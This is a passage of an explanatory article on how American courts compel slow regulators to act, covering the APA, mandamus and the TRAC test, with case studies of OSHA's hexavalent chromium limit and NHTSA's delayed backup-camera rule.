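# Court orders that make slow regulators act, and whether they could work for AI

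## How a court can order a regulator to act

A delay suit is a lawsuit asking a court to order a public body, usually a regulator, to take an action it has put off. The action is often a rule, such as a limit on a toxic metal in factory air or a safety requirement for new cars. Delay needs its own remedy because a court can examine a regulator's reasons for refusing to deal with a danger, but if the regulator goes on studying the danger for ten years, there may be no decision to examine.

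American courts have for decades heard cases asking them to make a slow regulator act, and the European Union and India have procedures that serve a similar purpose. People have now begun to bring the same kind of complaint over rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the experience is American, and the American cases rest on a fairly small body of law: a statute from 1946, an old English writ, and a six-part test that a court in Washington laid down in 1984.

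### From petition to final rule

In the United States, Congress passes a law that gives a federal agency authority over a subject, and the agency fills in the detail by making rules, which bind people much as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. An agency may start on a rule because Congress ordered one, because its own staff see a need, or because an outsider has filed a petition for rulemaking, a formal request to issue, change or repeal a rule. The agency gathers evidence and publishes a proposed rule, the public comments on it, and the agency considers the comments and issues a final rule with an explanation. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. A company or campaign group that dislikes the result can then sue. The court can vacate the rule, which cancels its legal effect, or remand it, which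 sends it back for the agency to make or explain again.

This process takes between one and two years on average, with wide variation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). A rule can stall at any stage. The agency may never answer the petition, may agree that the danger calls for a rule but never propose one, or may receive comments on a proposal but never issue a final rule. Some delay is reasonable, since staff have to digest technical evidence and may have more urgent work. *Agency Delay* also lists worse causes, including capture by special interests and mismanagement. A judge in a delay suit has to distinguish the good reasons from the bad, though they look much the same from outside the agency.

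Congress can set a statutory deadline, a date by which the law requires the regulator to act. It sets none for the vast majority of rules, so most plaintiffs have to rely on the general provisions of the APA.

### The legal routes

Section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act gives interested persons the right to petition for a rule. Section 555(b) requires an agency to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time". Under section 706(1), a reviewing court "shall" compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Under section 706(2), a court can set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, which roughly means unreasonable or badly explained.

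Filing a petition obliges the agency to answer, though not to agree. If years pass without an answer, the petitioner can sue under section 706(1), arguing that the agency has taken too long. If the agency refuses, whether immediately or after a delay suit, the petitioner can challenge its reasons under section 706(2). A petition is therefore worth filing even where Congress has set no deadline and ordered no rule.

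The older route is mandamus, a court order requiring an official to perform a duty the law already imposes. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, trace it from the English royal courts to the Mandamus Act of 1962, which extended the power to issue these orders to federal trial courts outside the capital. A plaintiff must show that they have a clear right to relief, that the official has a clear duty, and that no other adequate remedy exists. Even then, the judge has discretion to refuse the order.

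Many of these cases begin in an appeals court because of a second form of mandamus. Congress often sends challenges to an agency's final decisions straight to one of the federal courts of appeals, which are known as circuits. If the agency never finishes, there is no final decision to challenge. The appeals court can therefore order the agency to act under the All Writs Act, to protect the court's future jurisdiction.

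Gavoor and Platt think judges are mistaken to treat mandamus and section 706(1) as interchangeable, as they often do. Section 706(1) uses the word "shall", which leaves a judge less room to refuse. But they argue that it covers only actions that would count as a final agency decision once complete, such as a rule or the denial of a licence. Mandamus may cover other actions too. Their examples include appointing members to the National Kiwifruit Board and setting up a research programme at the government's standards institute to inform technical standards for biometric identification.

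### Which duties, and whose injury

Neither route works unless the agency has a duty to act, and the Supreme Court defined what kind of duty in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to keep fit for preservation as wilderness. The Court rejected the claim, holding that a plaintiff under section 706(1) must point to a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. The Bureau had a broad goal and wide freedom in how to reach it, and judges who enforced a goal like that would end up managing the land themselves.

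For rules, the "discrete" half of the test is seldom the obstacle, since issuing a rule or answering a petition is a discrete act. The harder question is usually whether the wording of the law requires the agency to act. Courts have found a duty where Congress wrote that an agency "shall establish, by regulation, minimum standards" for certain devices within a year. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears much of the litigation against agencies, found no duty where Congress wrote that the Secretary of Commerce "may" prepare a plan to protect river herring and shad. Even the word "shall" does not always create a duty that a court can enforce. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began a review of its environmental procedures and then did nothing more for over six years. The law said that agencies "shall continue to review" such procedures and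 revise them "as necessary", and a court held that it could not compel a decision.

Courts are even more reluctant to order an agency to enforce a rule than to order it to write one. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. It reasoned that an agency, like a prosecutor, must weigh the chance of success against limited staff when choosing whom to pursue, and that courts have no obvious standard for judging that choice. Congress can supply a standard by passing a law that limits the agency's discretion. Without such a law, people may have a case if they want an agency to write a missing rule, but usually not if they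 want it to apply an existing rule to a particular company.

The plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that is traceable to the agency's conduct and that the court can remedy. A welder who breathes metal dust every day while the agency postpones a limit has standing. Believing that agencies should obey the law is not enough, and neither is filing a petition by itself. Unions and campaign groups generally sue on behalf of members who have been hurt or face a real risk. Dangers that pose a small risk to everyone are harder to bring to court, because each plaintiff has to show that their own risk is more than speculative.

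### The six factors

Suppose the duty and the injury are there. How late is too late? The usual answer comes from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, or TRAC, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1984. Consumer groups wanted the Federal Communications Commission to rule on whether AT&T owed telephone customers money for alleged overcharges, and after five years it had not done so. The judges asked whether the delay was "so egregious as to warrant mandamus" and gave six considerations for deciding. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013) quotes them in full. In substance they are:

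1. A "rule of reason" must govern the time an agency takes.
2. A timetable from Congress, or some other sign of the speed it expects, can give that rule its content.
3. Courts tolerate less delay where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider what speeding up this action would do to the agency's other work of equal or higher priority.
5. The court should weigh what interests the delay harms, and how badly.
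6. The court need not find any impropriety in order to call the delay unreasonable.

An invented case shows how the factors work. Congress has passed a law under which a consumer agency "shall promptly issue" a carbon monoxide standard for portable heaters. A parents' group petitions for the standard, and the agency agrees that the heaters are dangerous and promises a proposal within eighteen months. Seven years later, it has published nothing. That delay seems to count against the agency under the first factor, and the word "promptly" counts against it under the second, though it is vaguer than a date. Carbon monoxide kills people, which settles the third factor and most of the fifth in the group's favor. The agency's best argument is under the fourth factor, because the dozen engineers who would work on the standard are also working on battery fires, which kill more people. Nobody has acted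 in bad faith, but the sixth factor doesn't require bad faith. The group would probably get an order of some kind, though it would probably lose if the overdue rule concerned the wording of heater warranties.

In practice, the decisions are less orderly. In TRAC itself, the court did not grant mandamus, because only money was at stake and the agency had promised to hurry. The D.C. Circuit excused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for taking almost three years to decide whether to regulate strip mines under the Clean Air Act. Yet in 1983, shortly before TRAC, it had ruled against the workplace safety regulator for a delay of about three years over ethylene oxide, a hazardous gas. Health was at stake in both cases, and the outcomes seem to have differed because of how grave and immediate the judges thought the danger was and how much visible progress the agency had made. The EPA had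 held public meetings and published reports. In other cases, courts found an eight-year wait for a decision on railway rates too long but accepted a ten-year wait for a decision on permanent residence.

The fourth factor often decides the case, as in the classic example, *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991). The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on generic drug applications like Barr's, and the agency was far behind. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the FDA was violating the deadline but refused to order it to act. Moving Barr to the front of the queue would push every other applicant back one place, with no gain overall, and the judges saw no reason to reward the company that happened to sue. They wrote that courts are traditionally "slow to assume command over an agency's choice of priorities."

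That reasoning fits individual applications better than rules. A drug approval helps one company, while a rule on heaters protects everybody who owns one, so the person who sues is not jumping ahead of others who want the same thing. But projects still compete for staff. If a court order moves engineers to heaters, they are not working on batteries, and the people at risk from batteries are not parties to the case.

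### When the agency has missed a deadline set by Congress

In some courts, a judge must order an agency to act once it has missed a statutory deadline. The Tenth Circuit held in 1999, in a case about the habitat of an endangered fish, that action an agency has failed to take by a fixed date is "unlawfully withheld", and that the court must compel it because section 706(1) uses the word "shall". The court considers whether a delay is reasonable only where Congress set no date. The Fourth Circuit agreed in 2018, in South Carolina's suit over plutonium that the federal government had not removed from the state on time. It held that a court must order the agency to act "regardless of equitable or policy considerations."

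The D.C. Circuit and several others treat a missed deadline as one of the six factors. It carries a lot of weight, but the other factors can outweigh it, as they did in *Barr*. Gavoor and Platt point out that the two camps also disagree about what the words mean. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits have read "withheld" to mean a failure or refusal to act, rather than mere lateness, and Gavoor and Platt think this is the better reading.

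Judges disagree about who should set priorities when an agency has more duties than staff. Those who enforce deadlines automatically can argue that Congress has already set them, and that a court that weighs them again is rewriting the statute. Those who balance a deadline against the agency's other duties reply that an agency may have five overdue duties and staff for two, and that courts shouldn't set its priorities by which duty reaches them first. The Eighth Circuit has added that Congress can police its own deadlines, and that courts should not become their "ultimate monitor". Congress could avoid the dispute with a hammer provision, a clause that automatically triggers a set consequence if the regulator misses its deadline.

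A court that balances competing considerations can still eventually order an agency to act. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped work on a licence application for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, although it still had about $11 million and the law required it to continue. The D.C. Circuit put off a decision several times, then granted mandamus. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that letting agencies disregard the law in this way would significantly alter the separation of powers. Judge Merrick Garland dissented. He thought the order was useless because the money could not pay for finishing the work.

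### The attack on TRAC

The most direct recent challenge to the test came from an immigration case. In April 2021 Baoming Chen, a Chinese citizen living in the United States, filed a nine-page application for a waiver that would let him return after a visa interview abroad. The immigration service had not decided by February 2023, so he sued. Fifteen months later a trial judge applied the TRAC factors and dismissed the suit as premature, because the service generally took applications in the order they arrived and a court order would only move Chen to the front of the line. Chen filed his appeal on a Friday in August 2024, and the service approved his application the following Monday. The appeals court then dismissed the case as moot, meaning nothing was left for it to decide.

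His lawyers, Tutt, Callahan and colleagues, took both problems to the Supreme Court in *Chen v. Noem*. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), they argued first that TRAC has replaced the standard Congress wrote. The APA uses the word "unreasonably", but the judges in TRAC, who were considering a request for mandamus, asked whether the delay was "egregious", and later courts applied that higher bar to ordinary APA suits. Second, they argued that courts measure an agency against its own usual pace, so a growing backlog makes each new delay look normal. They also objected to competing priorities as an excuse, because a court would not uphold a badly reasoned rule on the ground that the agency had been busy, and an agency that is late with everything can always point to its other late work. In their view, a judge should first decide whether the delay was unreasonable and consider the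 agency's workload only when choosing the remedy.

In a letter titled *Waiver*, Sauer (2026), the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, gave up the right to respond to the petition unless the justices asked for a response. On March 30, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear the case, with no recorded dissent. Such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits, but it leaves TRAC in place. A federal court applied the TRAC factors again in 2026 to an election petition.

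Gavoor and Platt reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They collect complaints that the factors can support any result, that nobody knows quite what a "rule of reason" is, and that the test ignores why the agency was late. One study for a federal advisory body found courts condemning delays as short as five months and accepting others as long as ten years. Gavoor and Platt also read the 103 published appeals court opinions from 1992 to 2022 in which a plaintiff relied on section 706(1), and found that the plaintiff usually lost. That count leaves out settlements, unappealed trial court rulings and cases in which the agency acted before judgment, so it probably understates what suing achieves. They want to replace TRAC with a more structured inquiry into the agency's operations, the deadlines Congress set and the effect on the people waiting. Chen's lawyers wanted courts to ignore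 an agency's workload when deciding liability, whereas Gavoor and Platt want judges to look at it more closely.

The present test is defensible because Congress imposes duties in many forms, from a fixed date to a vague hope, and a single bright line would fit few of them. The judges in TRAC called their standard "hardly ironclad" and offered it as guidance. An agency that is suddenly ordered to act may do sloppy work or neglect people who have not sued. The First Circuit gave the best answer to the worry about neglect in 1978, in a case about slow disability hearings in Maine. It reasoned that enforcing almost any legal right affects how someone allocates scarce resources, and that courts enforce rights anyway.

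Chen's argument about an agency's usual pace seems strongest for applications that arrive by the thousand, since there are enough of them to establish a usual pace. Rules are few and differ from one another, so a judge in a rulemaking case is more likely to look at the agency's broken promises. Dropping TRAC would probably help plaintiffs in rulemaking cases less than it would help people like Chen, since a judge who found against the agency would still have to consider its workload when setting a deadline.

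### What the court can order

Courts seldom order an agency to act at once, even when it loses a delay suit. Judges tend to start with the least intrusive remedy and escalate from there. In TRAC, the court kept the case open and made the agency say when it expected to finish. Courts often ask for regular progress reports as well. The next step is to ask the agency to propose a schedule, which the court accepts unless it is unreasonable. When the workplace safety regulator had spent six years on a limit for cadmium, another toxic metal, the court accepted the agency's estimate of the time it still needed and warned that any further delay would violate the court's order.

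A stronger order sets a date that the court chooses itself. The D.C. Circuit gave the regulator thirty days to propose its ethylene oxide rule, and in 2020 the Ninth Circuit gave the EPA ninety days to answer a petition about a pesticide in pet products. If an agency disobeys, the court's last step is to hold it in contempt, which can in principle bring fines or even imprisonment. Gavoor and Platt report that judges use these sanctions sparingly and rely on the embarrassment of a public finding. Agencies generally comply, perhaps most readily when the order is clear. Starting with a weaker order can take longer, because a plaintiff who wins only a request for a timetable may have to come back a year later to ask for a date.

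None of these orders determines what the rule will contain. In *Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* the Supreme Court said that a judge may require an agency to issue regulations promptly but may not set out their content. Congress left the content to the agency, which has the experts and must first hear from the public; comments would be pointless if a judge had already decided what the rule would say. Judges can review the finished rule if someone challenges it under section 706(2). They can't strike it down for being late, since rules that an agency issues after a deadline keep the force of law. An agency can therefore comply with a court order on time by issuing a weak rule or, if its only duty was to answer a petition, by refusing the petition and giving reasons. The people who sued then have to bring a second case to challenge those reasons.

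## Hexavalent chromium: a workplace limit with no deadline

Workers breathe in hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal chromium that comes mostly from industry, when they plate metal with chrome, weld stainless steel or make certain pigments. It can perforate the wall between the nostrils, and it causes asthma and lung cancer. In the early 1990s, American law allowed up to 52 micrograms of it per cubic metre of workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had adopted that limit in 1971 from a 1943 recommendation, which was meant to prevent damage to the nose and took no account of cancer. Congress had set no date for replacing the limit.

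Campaigners for a lower limit went three times to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. They lost a delay suit in 1998 and won one in 2002. In 2006 they challenged the rule that resulted from their victory, and the court rejected most of the challenge in 2009.

### Ten target dates

In July 1993 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard. They wanted the exposure limit cut to one two-hundredth of its existing level (Public Citizen, *Consumer Group, Labor Union Say Government Standards Don't Protect Workers*, 1993). OSHA can issue an emergency standard without notice and comment only if workers face "grave danger". It said the evidence did not meet that test, but agreed that exposure at the legal limit could cause extra lung cancers. In a letter that Public Citizen dates to March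 1994, OSHA promised to propose an ordinary rule by March 1995.

A month later OSHA moved the date to May 1995, and then to December. Chief Judge Becker (2002), in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao*, counted ten target dates, all of which OSHA missed. OSHA had commissioned a risk assessment, the Crump Report, which estimated that 45 years of work at the legal limit would cause between 88 and 342 extra cancer deaths per thousand workers. OSHA endorsed the analysis in 1996. It wrote that there appeared to be "no dispute" that the limit was too high, and said it was considering a new one between 0.5 and 5.

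### Why the court refused in 1998

Public Citizen and the union sued OSHA in late 1997. OSHA blamed the delay on budget cuts, government shutdowns, new duties to consult small businesses and a major new study it had to examine. It gave September 1999 as its latest date for a proposal.

The Third Circuit rejected the petition in March 1998. Judge Aldisert (1998), in *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Union v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, weighed much the same considerations as the TRAC factors. He accepted that courts should tolerate less delay where lives are at stake, but only if the evidence showed that the delay was doing serious harm, and industry groups had cast doubt on that. Pigment makers objected that the death estimates assumed exposure at the full legal limit every working day for 45 years, that many of their workers wore respirators, and that nobody had linked their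 own compound, lead chromate, to cancer. Chromium producers and users complained that the studies had not properly separated the effects of chromium from those of smoking and asbestos. Given this dispute, Aldisert wrote, the court was "not in a position to tell the Secretary how to do her job." He also found that OSHA had been gathering data all along and had not yet fallen too far behind its own schedule.

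The court reasonably deferred to OSHA on disputed science, but it had less reason to rely on the September 1999 date, since six earlier dates had already passed. It also refused the petitioners' request to keep the case open and require progress reports. These steps would have put little burden on OSHA and exposed the next postponement at once.

### What had changed by 2002

September 1999 passed without a proposal. OSHA then aimed for June 2001, and later for September 2001. In December 2001 it reclassified the project from "high priority" to "long-term action", with a date "to be determined". Public Citizen went back to court early in 2002, again with a union. At the hearing that November, OSHA's lawyer conceded that the agency might take another ten or even twenty years to issue a rule, if it issued one at all.

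Becker and his two colleagues ruled on December 24 that the delay was unreasonable. OSHA argued that its published target dates were not binding. The judges agreed that missing one was not unlawful in itself, but they treated the repeated misses as a sign of how the agency was handling the project. They counted nine years since OSHA announced the rulemaking, and they knew of no reported case in which a court had reviewed such a long delay without ordering action. Courts had previously found OSHA's delays too long after about six years for cadmium and three for ethylene oxide.

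The health evidence had become stronger too. In the 1990s industry groups had urged OSHA to wait for a Johns Hopkins University study, expecting it to be the most accurate yet. The study appeared in August 2000 and confirmed the elevated risk. It covered more lung cancer deaths than earlier studies and included direct measurements of hexavalent chromium, as well as smoking information for most of the workers. OSHA now said that it had not finished evaluating the study, that the study acknowledged some limitations, and that nobody had settled whether every chromium compound was equally dangerous. It also feared that a court would strike down a premature rule, as had happened with its benzene limit.

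Those difficulties were real, and the question about pigments was as open as it had been in 1998. But the judges no longer thought such doubts could justify waiting. The law required OSHA to act on the "best available evidence", and the notice-and-comment process would let everybody argue about the details. Some of the Hopkins results had been public since 1995, before the first suit, so the science had probably changed less than OSHA's position. The agency had said it was waiting for a study, then demoted the project about sixteen months after the study confirmed the danger.

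OSHA's claim that it had competing work had also weakened. In 1998 it could point to a queue of other rules and a date for this one. It then finished several of those rules, and took an ergonomics standard from proposal to final rule in less than a year. By 2002 it said that a new administration had frozen rulemaking until its own appointees arrived, and that the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters had then diverted staff. The judges took these explanations seriously but held that other priorities "might explain slow progress", not indefinite delay. Scott Nelson, who argued the case for Public Citizen, said in EHS Today's *Federal Court Compels OSHA to Issue Hexavalent Chromium Rule* that the agency's list of planned rules had become shorter by then. According to him, OSHA's lawyers said that it had not decided its priorities, and that the decision was none of the court's business.

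The two panels had no judge in common, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the record OSHA created between the two cases was about as favorable to a plaintiff as it could have been.

### A timetable from a mediator

On December 4, while the judges were finishing their opinion, OSHA announced that it was starting the rulemaking after all. Becker wrote that the panel's evident displeasure at the hearing seemed to have prompted the announcement. The case continued because OSHA had given no dates.

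Public Citizen wanted a proposed rule within 90 days and a final rule about a year later. OSHA called that unrealistic because it had to convene a panel on the effects on small businesses and submit its economic analysis to the White House budget office, whose review could take up to 90 days. The judges felt unqualified to choose between these positions and worried about the damage a hasty limit could do. They sent both sides to mediation with Walter Stapleton, a senior judge of the same court. To keep the talks from causing more delay, they allowed 60 days and said they would impose their own schedule if the talks failed.

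The two sides did not agree on a schedule. According to Public Citizen's *Court Orders OSHA to Protect Workers From Hexavalent Chromium*, OSHA wanted more than four years, the group wanted two, and Stapleton recommended about three. EHS Today put OSHA's request at almost four years, ending in November 2006. The court adopted Stapleton's recommendation over OSHA's objection. Its order of April 2, 2003 required a proposed rule by October 4, 2004, a final rule by January 18, 2006, and ten progress reports (Becker, 2003). The court would move the dates only for major changes in circumstances that nobody could have anticipated.

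OSHA published its proposal on the last permitted day. In December 2005 it asked for six more weeks to issue the final rule. EHS Today's *OSHA Gets Extension to Publish Hex Chrome Rule* (2006) attributed the request to delays caused by the response to Hurricane Katrina. The court granted the extension one day before the deadline, and OSHA issued the rule on the new date, February 28, 2006.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
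|---|---|---|
| Petition | July 1993 | – |
| First suit | Late 1997 | Over 4 years |
| Court refuses to order a rule | March 1998 | A few months |
| Second suit | Early 2002 | Almost 4 years |
| Court finds the delay unreasonable | December 2002 | About 10 months |
| Court sets the timetable | April 2003 | Just over 3 months |
| Final rule | February 2006 | 2 years 11 months |

The whole process took twelve years and seven months, of which the second suit and the rulemaking it forced took about four. The court's deadline saved around ten months compared with the schedule OSHA had requested, and may have saved much more compared with the ten or twenty years its lawyer had mentioned. Public Citizen's *Comments on OSHA's Proposed Rule on Hexavalent Chromium* stated that there would have been no rulemaking without the lawsuit. The group had an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events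 supports the claim.

### From 52 to 1 to 5

The proposal would have cut the limit from 52 to 1, the level that NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace health, had recommended for most chromium compounds in 1975. The final rule set it at 5.

OSHA estimated how many extra lung cancer deaths would occur among workers exposed at each limit for 45 years. It expected between 101 and 351 deaths per thousand workers at 52, and between 10 and 45 at 5, according to the full text of the rule in the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006). For a limit of 1, the estimate was between 2.1 and 9.1, according to the Third Circuit's *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA* (2009). The estimate for the old limit is close to the Crump Report's, so a decade of further study had left the number better supported but not much changed.

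The new limit therefore removed roughly nine-tenths of the estimated risk at the old one. The remaining risk was still large by the usual legal standard, because the Supreme Court has suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as significant. OSHA itself called the remaining risk "clearly significant".

OSHA justified the number on grounds of feasibility. The law requires the most protective standard "to the extent feasible", which courts take to cover both technological and economic feasibility. A limit is technologically feasible if a typical firm can meet it in most of its operations through measures such as ventilation, without relying on respirators. OSHA treats respirators as a last resort because they fit badly, make it harder to see and depend on correct use. A limit is economically feasible if it would not threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure.

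OSHA concluded that a limit of 1 failed these tests for 56% of the 558,000 exposed workers. Welders were by far the largest group, at 270,000. Some common kinds of stainless steel welding could not meet that limit without respirators, and OSHA counted all welders in the 56% because they switch between tasks and work side by side. OSHA found a limit of 1 too expensive for independent electroplating shops, since it would have cost them 2.7% of revenue and 65% of profits, compared with 1.24% of revenue for a limit of 5.

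That left nearly 250,000 workers in jobs for which OSHA had not ruled out a limit of 1, but OSHA set their limit at 5 as well. It argued that separate limits would have required far more evidence and would have been hard to enforce in workplaces with several sources of chromium. OSHA also gave employers four years to install ventilation and similar controls, up from two in the proposal. Some workers could therefore wait until May 2010 for these controls, almost seventeen years after the petition. The final rule was stricter than the proposal in a few ways. For example, it added a duty to measure exposure in shipyards and on construction sites.

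There is little evidence that the court's deadline led to the weaker limit. OSHA had used uniform limits for other toxic substances, and 5 was already the top of the range it was considering in 1996, before anyone had sued.

### Back to court over the number

Public Citizen and the steelworkers' union challenged the rule as too weak, while several industry groups challenged it as too strict. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) describes a settlement that ended one of these disputes and that Public Citizen and the union also signed. Under it, metal-finishing shops could choose to install controls by the end of 2008 in return for temporary relief from some of the respirator requirements.

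The Third Circuit decided the rest of the case in February 2009. Public Citizen argued that OSHA had exaggerated the obstacles to a limit of 1. By Public Citizen's count, the obstacles affected only about 107,000 workers, or 19% of the total, because most welders could meet that limit without respirators. The court replied that OSHA had adequately explained why it could not separate welders into high-exposure and low-exposure groups. Public Citizen also pointed out that the rule let employers rely on respirators when painting large aircraft parts, and asked why OSHA could not accept more respirator use elsewhere to get a lower limit. The judges dismissed this as illogical, which seems harsh, although an exception for a few thousand painters is much easier to defend than one for a large share of the country's welders. They upheld the uniform limit as a policy choice that OSHA had reasonably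 drawn from its record. They had only limits of 1 and 5 to consider, because neither Public Citizen nor the power companies challenging the rule had made a case for anything in between.

Public Citizen won on one point. OSHA's proposed rule would have required employers to tell workers the results of all air monitoring, as every earlier OSHA standard with a monitoring requirement had done. The final rule required this only when exposure exceeded the limit, and OSHA had never said why, so the court sent that provision back for an explanation. The court rejected the rest of Public Citizen's challenge and all of the power companies' challenge, so the limit of 5 stayed in place.

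The earlier victory did not help Public Citizen in this argument. In 2002 the group had to show that OSHA was taking too long, and the agency's own broken promises and admissions proved it. To overturn the limit, the group had to show that no reasonable regulator could have chosen 5. That involved technical questions, on which judges defer to the agency, and OSHA had compiled the record. In 2002 the judges had found OSHA's duty to act in the statute's sentence about setting the most protective standard, but that sentence also includes the words "to the extent feasible", which OSHA used to defend its limit.

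In January 2013, NIOSH moved further from OSHA's limit by recommending 0.2, one twenty-fifth of the legal limit, according to STERC's *OSHA Hexavalent Chrome PEL Page*. The 2003 order had required OSHA to issue one rule, and OSHA had done so, so anyone who wanted to force it to consider the lower limit would have to start with a new petition.

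## Backup cameras: a car-safety rule with a missed deadline

Congress gave OSHA no deadline for chromium, so the campaigners had to rely on the agency's broken promises. The campaigners for backup cameras started from a stronger position because Congress had set a deadline by statute. But the statute also let the regulator move the deadline, which it did four times.

The law followed a death in 2002, when Greg Gulbransen, a doctor in Syosset, New York, was backing his SUV into the driveway and ran over his two-year-old son Cameron, who was too small to appear in any of the mirrors. Seetharaman's *Consumer Groups Sue the DOT Over Delay in Backup Camera Rule* cites a 2010 estimate by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Department of Transportation that sets vehicle safety standards. NHTSA estimated that such accidents killed an average of 292 people a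 year and injured 18,000. About 44% of the dead were children under five.

### A deadline with a way out

The *Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007* gave the U.S. Secretary of Transportation one year to start work on a rule that would let drivers see behind their vehicles, and three years to finish it. President George W. Bush signed the Act on February 28, 2008, so the final rule was due on February 28, 2011. Carmakers could meet the standard with mirrors, sensors, cameras or other technology, and would have up to four years after the final rule to comply fully. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, with the support of Barack Obama, whose administration later delayed the rule.

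If the Secretary determined that a deadline "cannot be met", Section 4 of the Act required him to set a new one and give his reasons to two committees of Congress. It did not limit how far or how often he could move the date. Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, calls this structure unusual. He thinks a court could probably review the Secretary's reasons, though he admits that this is not self-evident. Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012 and worked on this rule.

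In the same Act, Congress addressed another danger without asking the department to write a rule. It required cars with automatic transmissions built after September 1, 2010 to stay in "park" until the driver presses the brake, so the department had nothing to postpone. Congress could do this because it knew exactly what it wanted carmakers to install. For rear visibility, it named the problem and left the department to choose the solution, without saying how to weigh safety against cost.

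### The price of a camera

In 2009 NHTSA officials brought Sunstein some early figures. Extra mirrors cost little but did almost nothing, and sensors cost more but helped only slightly. Only cameras would prevent many deaths, and Sunstein recalls that they would cost about $15 million per life saved.

Since 1981, presidents have told agencies to show, as far as the law allows, that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and to choose the option with the greatest net benefit. All three options failed that test, and cameras failed by the widest margin because they cost the most in total, even though they cost the least per life saved. Some of Sunstein's staff objected, but he told NHTSA that his office would probably be receptive to cameras.

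In December 2010, NHTSA proposed a rule that in practice required backup cameras. It estimated that the cameras would add $58 to $203 to the price of a vehicle, cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year in total, and prevent 95 to 112 deaths and 7,072 to 8,374 injuries a year. The benefits NHTSA could put a dollar value on, including avoided property damage, came to less than half the cost. The net cost was $11.8 million to $19.7 million per life saved, and the Department of Transportation then valued a life at $6.1 million.

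NHTSA argued that these figures left out too much, since many victims had nearly their whole lives ahead of them, the driver was often a parent, and cameras also make parking easier. If those unpriced benefits were worth $65 to $79 per vehicle, the rule would be worth its cost. Carmakers had at first supported the law, but *Group takes fight for rear-view cameras to court* (Robillard, 2013) reported that they objected to a rule that ignored cheaper mirrors and sensors.

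### Four new deadlines

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the final rule itself, gives the department's account of each postponement.

| Deadline | Why the department moved it |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2011 | To take more comments and hold a public hearing and a workshop |
| December 31, 2011 | To deal with many comments and complex issues |
| February 29, 2012 | To test a wider range of drivers and vehicles |
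| December 31, 2012 | To study crashes of vehicles that already had cameras |
| January 2, 2015 | Not moved |

Part of the delay happened outside the department. In November 2011, the department sent a draft final rule for review to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that includes the regulatory review office Sunstein led. In the chromium case, OSHA had told the court that this review could take up to 90 days. The camera rule was under review for 19 months, until the department withdrew it in June 2013.

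Robillard reported that the budget office had balked at a cost of up to $3 billion. Sunstein gives a milder account, in which officials broadly supported the 2010 proposal but worried about its cost because carmakers were struggling and faced several other new rules.

The draft's long stay at the budget office makes the department's stated reasons for delay harder to accept. The draft final rule had been there for three months when the department told Congress in February 2012 that it needed more research. NHTSA finished that research during 2012, yet the department missed the December deadline and did not set another for almost six months. The outgoing Secretary, Ray LaHood, then chose January 2015. Newsday reported that he called for more analysis of the rule's cost in his letter to Congress. He also asked in the letter for time to collect more crash investigations. The campaign group Kids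 And Cars objected in its *Letter to Secretary Foxx on Rear Visibility Standard* that NHTSA had already investigated scores of crashes in which the driver could not see the victim.

### The suit

Gulbransen sued the department on September 25, 2013, together with Susan Auriemma, who had injured her three-year-old daughter in the same way. Kids And Cars, Consumers Union and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety joined them, and Public Citizen represented them all. They filed directly in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, and asked it to declare the delay unreasonable and order a final rule within 90 days.

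According to Public Citizen's *As Death Toll Grows, Obama Administration's Transportation Department Sued* (2013), the plaintiffs argued that the department was taking more than twice as long as Congress had allowed, and that people were dying as a result. Section 4 let the Secretary set a new date only if the old one "cannot be met", and they argued that he had never shown this. NHTSA itself had described its existing research as "extensive".

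This reading of Section 4 seems right. "Cannot" is stricter than "should not", and if wanting more evidence were enough, the Secretary could postpone the rule indefinitely. In the department's favor, Congress had left the decision to the Secretary, and he had reported each new date to the committees. Courts disagree about whether they must order action when an agency misses a statutory deadline. Here a court would first have had to decide whether the department had missed one at all, since the latest deadline was still more than a year away.

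Public Citizen also said the delay had already allowed 237 to 280 preventable deaths. It appears to have multiplied NHTSA's estimate that cameras would prevent 95 to 112 deaths a year by the two and a half years since February 2011. But NHTSA's estimate assumed that every vehicle on the road had a camera. Under the original schedule, only 10% of new vehicles would have needed one by September 2012 and 40% by September 2013, and older vehicles would have stayed on the road for years. Most of the deaths caused by the delay would therefore have come later. The total would also have been lower than Public Citizen calculated, because many carmakers were installing cameras anyway.

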